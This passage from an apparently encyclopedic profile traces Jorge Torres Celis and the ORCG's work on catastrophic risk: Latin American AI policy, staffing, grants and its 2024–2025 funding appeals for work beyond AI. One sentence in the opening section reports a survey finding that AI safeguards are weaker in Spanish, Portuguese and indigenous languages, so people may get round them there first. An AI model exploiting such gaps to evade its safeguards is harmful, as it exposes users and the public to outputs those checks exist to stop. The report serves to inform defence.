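The argument about law looks the weakest of these in late 2026. *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety*, a Brazilian researcher's survey of the field, finds that Peru has binding general rules, while bills in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia follow the European model. It also finds that none of these texts sets a computing threshold or addresses loss of control. Europe has delayed its own high-risk rules, and Spain's AI governance law was still in parliament in mid-2026, according to Management Solutions (2026).

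The case for talent is better. The Brazilian survey describes a community of a couple of hundred people in Buenos Aires that publishes technical safety research, although two well-known training programmes in Brazil and Mexico have closed and many people who enter the field still go abroad. The survey also gives a good reason to care about AI's effects in the region: safeguards work less well in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, so people may find ways around them there first and then use those methods elsewhere.

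Diplomacy could still be useful on a modest scale. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) says binding regional agreements are unlikely because Latin America has no common framework for AI, has fragmented institutions and depends on foreign technology companies. It says countries will probably cooperate more easily on training officials, reporting incidents and agreeing on how to classify risks. ORCG had already worked on incident reporting and risk classification in June 2023, when it proposed the incident database to Spain and published its list of nine risks.

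## Running and funding ORCG from 2023 to 2026

Torres Celis signed first on ORCG's posts about its work in 2023 and 2024, a recruitment notice and two appeals for money. These posts and a few grant records are almost the only information on how ORCG was run. ORCG wrote the posts partly to attract donors, and they describe what it produced in much more detail than who did the work.

### Who was in charge

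Torres Celis's only known title is project coordinator, from the announcement by Sevilla and colleagues in March 2023. Two other people have been described as director. Sevilla uses the title on his personal website, which is undated but lists a paper from 2024. In its account of 2024, ORCG refers to "our director Juan Garcia". A copy of García's profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, also lists director as his current job. The copy probably dates from the second half of 2025, because it shows an eight-month-old donation to a project for the first quarter of that year.

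Sevilla co-signed the February 2024 recruitment notice but none of the three later posts on Bas's forum page, all of which García signed. García therefore probably took over as director during 2024, though he and Sevilla may have shared the title for a time. Torres Celis could also have become a director, but his name coming first among the signatures shows only that he published the posts.

His comments on the forum suggest that he dealt with donors and the public as well as with the team. He introduced himself as Jorge from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales and asked for help with a fundraising page that had not arrived from Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to charity. He also told a reader that ORCG might one day write food reports for other countries, as ALLFED had for Australia and the United States.

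### The first year

Torres Celis's most popular post is a news item about a new American law on global catastrophic risks, published on 7 March 2023, four days after ORCG introduced its team. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum, shows a score of 157 from readers' votes, about twice that of his next most popular post. When a reader pointed out a mistake in the summary, Torres Celis agreed and explained that the law gave responsibility to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency.

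JorgeTorresC and colleagues were a small team that had started with three months of funding. By December, they had written four reports and four academic papers, and journals had accepted three of the papers. They had also written two position papers, one on the final AI Act negotiations and one on how to define highly capable AI. They and the Simon Institute, which works on long-term governance, had responded to three United Nations policy briefs, on future generations, global shocks and digital technology. The team had also contributed to a paper by Epoch, Sevilla's research group, on improving AI systems without expensive retraining.

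According to the same account, ORCG's team wrote a chapter on the loss of sunlight for the disaster plan Argentina was then preparing, and a technical commission put it in its working manual. Outsiders cannot check the chapter because it is an internal government document, but the added detail makes ORCG's claim that it contributed to the draft more believable.

ORCG wrote in its theory of change that legislators had adopted several of its proposals for the EU AI Act, but it did not name the proposals. It published a retrospective on its part in the Act the following year.

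JorgeTorresC and colleagues also list five talks and workshops at outside events. Ulloa spoke at three (in Ecuador, Oxford and Colombia) and Bas at two (in Berlin and Barcelona). Torres Celis is not among the speakers, though he may have spoken at the online presentations of the team's own reports, which the list omits.

### Hiring, partners and events in 2024

ORCG wanted to become a leading organisation in its field within three years. On 13 February 2024 it advertised for three more people: one to work on AI policy, one to work on global catastrophic risk more generally, and a scientific diplomat. *We seek professionals to identify, prevent, and mitigate Global Catastrophic Risks* (JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) offered $2,000 a month for a 40-hour week. Recruits would work remotely as independent contractors, with a renewable six-month contract after a one-month trial. Applicants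 needed fluent Spanish and good English.

Three such contractors would cost $72,000 a year, about a tenth of the $733,000 Sevilla had wanted for 2023. The short contracts suggest that ORCG could not count on money much beyond the summer. ORCG does not seem to have announced whom it hired.

The next day, a two-day conference on global catastrophic risks opened at UNAM, where Torres Celis had earned his master's degree. *Reflecting on the First Conference on Global Catastrophic Risks for Spanish Speakers* (SMalagon, 2024) reports that about 80 people attended. ORCG organised the conference with UNAM's Faculty of Sciences, a human rights commission and Carreras con Impacto, a careers group. The organisers wanted to start academic discussion of the subject in Spanish and persuade students to work on it.

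SMalagon does not name Torres Celis. In its account of 2024, ORCG mentions a colloquium at UNAM, presumably the same event, and says that its director and "some team members" took part. Neither source shows that Torres Celis went, though as a UNAM graduate he would have been an obvious person to send.

The account lists ORCG's collaborators, including ALLFED, the Cambridge centre, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Global Shield (which lobbies governments on these risks) and the Mexican biosafety association AMexBio. It separately reports "stakeholder engagement" with bodies including the OECD, Spain's AI agency and the Mexican Social Security Institute (IMSS), which runs many of the country's hospitals. That phrase could mean anything from one meeting to months of joint work. ORCG was still working out 2025 projects with some of these bodies.

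The most useful new work outside AI was probably a survey of biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries. Respondents most wanted training programmes and stronger regulation, and their main difficulties were a lack of money, government support and continuing education. People who work in biosafety will naturally ask for more of it, but the survey gave ORCG a reason to offer training in particular, and ORCG soon asked donors to pay for some.

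ORCG's events that year included a presentation and a poster at the Cambridge Conference on Global Catastrophic Risk, a biosafety meeting in Buenos Aires and a tabletop exercise about a loss of sunlight in Argentina. The account does not list the speakers, so Torres Celis may have attended any of these events.

ORCG lists only a few pieces of press coverage, but they appeared in reputable newspapers. The Spanish newspaper *El País* published an opinion article, and the Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo* interviewed García. *El Heraldo* covered the new edition of the Latin America report, which has a prologue by former president Ernesto Zedillo. ORCG credits the new edition with much of the attention, which is plausible because a former president's involvement is likely to attract more press interest than a small research group would alone. ORCG doesn't mention Torres Celis in any of its descriptions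 of this coverage.

### Money for AI and little else

By late 2024, ORCG had money for AI but not for its other subjects. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $110,000 for ORCG's AI policy research and diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024) records a second grant in October 2024, of $212,510 over two years, for the AI Risk Explorer website. Longview Philanthropy supported ORCG's work on Europe's code of practice. ORCG expected its AI projects to have enough money through 2025.

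In *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*, published on 11 November, JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas (2024) asked donors to pay for the rest. They warned that without this money, most of the planned work on food, disease and disaster planning would probably not go ahead. They made a second appeal on 30 April 2025, also signed by Ulloa, Tinoco and Michelle Bruno. By then ORCG was at risk of ending all its projects outside AI.

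The two appeals had different lists of projects. The budgets below are presumably in US dollars.

| Subject | November 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster planning | Handbook on the OECD's framework for emerging critical risks: 100,000–150,000 | Help for four countries in using the framework: 60,000–250,000 |
| Food | Report on Brazil: 40,000–60,000; exercise with Argentine officials: 55,000–85,000 | Report and campaign in Brazil: 50,000–85,000 |
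| Disease | Study of Mexican hospitals during COVID-19: 25,000–40,000; paper on training for the Biological Weapons Convention: 35,000–60,000; study of pandemics and the North American trade agreement: 25,000–40,000 | Biosecurity workshop in Mexico: 38,000–78,000 |

The November projects would have cost at least $280,000 in total, less than the two Open Philanthropy grants for AI. In April ORCG asked for only $55,000, but wanted it within a month, to test whether donors were interested enough for the work to continue. That would have paid for the cheapest version of the Brazilian project or of the workshop, but not both, and would not have covered the OECD project.

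The OECD uses "emerging critical risks" to mean new or changing threats that could severely harm a country and that its government must learn to anticipate. ORCG was already working with the OECD delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica, and proposed to run foresight workshops and simulation exercises and help write strategic plans. This work could have reached four governments at once. However, the top of the budget range is more than four times the bottom, and ORCG did not explain what a donor would get for the larger sum.

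The Brazilian project had a clearer aim. ORCG believed that the government might now be willing to add an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario to its national risk register and prepare a response plan. Vasco Grilo's 2023 estimates had also put Brazil ahead of Argentina. In November, the team wrote that Brazil could save hundreds of millions of lives in a nuclear or volcanic winter, although the team had not yet written the report that would examine this claim. The Argentine case also showed how easily a change of government could keep an official's interest from producing much.

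The workshop would have trained people to identify biological threats in their own area and produced free teaching materials. It was the cheapest project, and the survey had shown that professionals wanted something like it. ORCG hoped it would reduce laboratory accidents, improve outbreak detection and help prevent bioterrorism, which were ambitious aims for one workshop.

### Should donors put AI first?

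In November, Torres Celis and his co-signatories argued for balance, welcoming the growth in AI safety funding but suggesting it could overshadow other dangers. They presented ORCG as an organisation that neglected none of them. This is not a very good argument for giving to ORCG, because donors can balance their giving by supporting several specialised groups, such as ALLFED for food. A better argument is that money goes further on risks that receive less of it, but the signatories gave no figures for what other donors were spending on each risk. They also promised the highest standards of transparency without publishing ORCG's annual spending or reserves, which a careful donor would want to see.

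In April, ORCG argued instead that rapid progress in AI made its other work more important, because AI could raise tensions between countries, weaken nuclear deterrence, speed up the design of biological weapons and make it easier to attack infrastructure. This is a better argument because it also appeals to donors who think AI is the greatest danger. If AI doubled the chance of nuclear war, a plan for feeding people afterwards would be worth twice as much.

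A later survey of emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risk, published in *One Earth* and summarised by Cremades (2026), gives the argument some support. Experts' scores put the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems first of 15 contributors, weak state capacity second, cascading failures of the world's food systems third, and AI in biological arms races eighth. Cremades argues that these dangers have common causes and that governments that deal with them one at a time will keep facing new ones. This view fits ORCG's work on general disaster planning particularly well. However, the ranking does not show how likely each catastrophe is.

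Donors who put AI first can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If AI makes nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely, then making AI safer reduces several risks at once, whereas a food plan helps only after one of them has happened. AI is also changing quickly, so there may be only a few years to influence its rules, while a nuclear winter plan could wait unless the war came first. Companies also spend far more on making AI more capable than anyone spends on making it safe, so AI safety can be short of money even during a funding boom.

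This is a good reason to give most of a large budget to AI, but a weaker reason to give AI all of it. AI safety work may fail, and a food plan would be useful whatever caused the war. ORCG was also asking for very little by the standards of large donors. Whether $50,000 would do more in Brazil than in AI policy depends mainly on how likely the government would be to adopt a plan and keep it, which ORCG did not estimate.

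### After the April 2025 appeal

Forum readers gave the emergency appeal 69 points, more than twice the score of ORCG's account of 2024, but nobody commented. Readers can vote without donating, so the score is a poor guide to how much they gave. ORCG does not appear to have announced whether it reached $55,000 or which of the three projects it kept.

The organisation itself probably survived the deadline, since it already had funding for AI and García's Manifund profile still listed him as director some months later. Open Philanthropy's grant for the AI Risk Explorer would have lasted until about October 2026 if it started when it was awarded. A 2026 copy of Bas's forum page shows no joint post after the appeal, but ORCG may have published elsewhere.

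No source was found on what Torres Celis is doing in 2026 or whether he still works at ORCG. The funding shortage affected food, disease and disaster planning, the subjects of most of the reports he co-authored, so his job was probably less secure than the job of a colleague working on AI.
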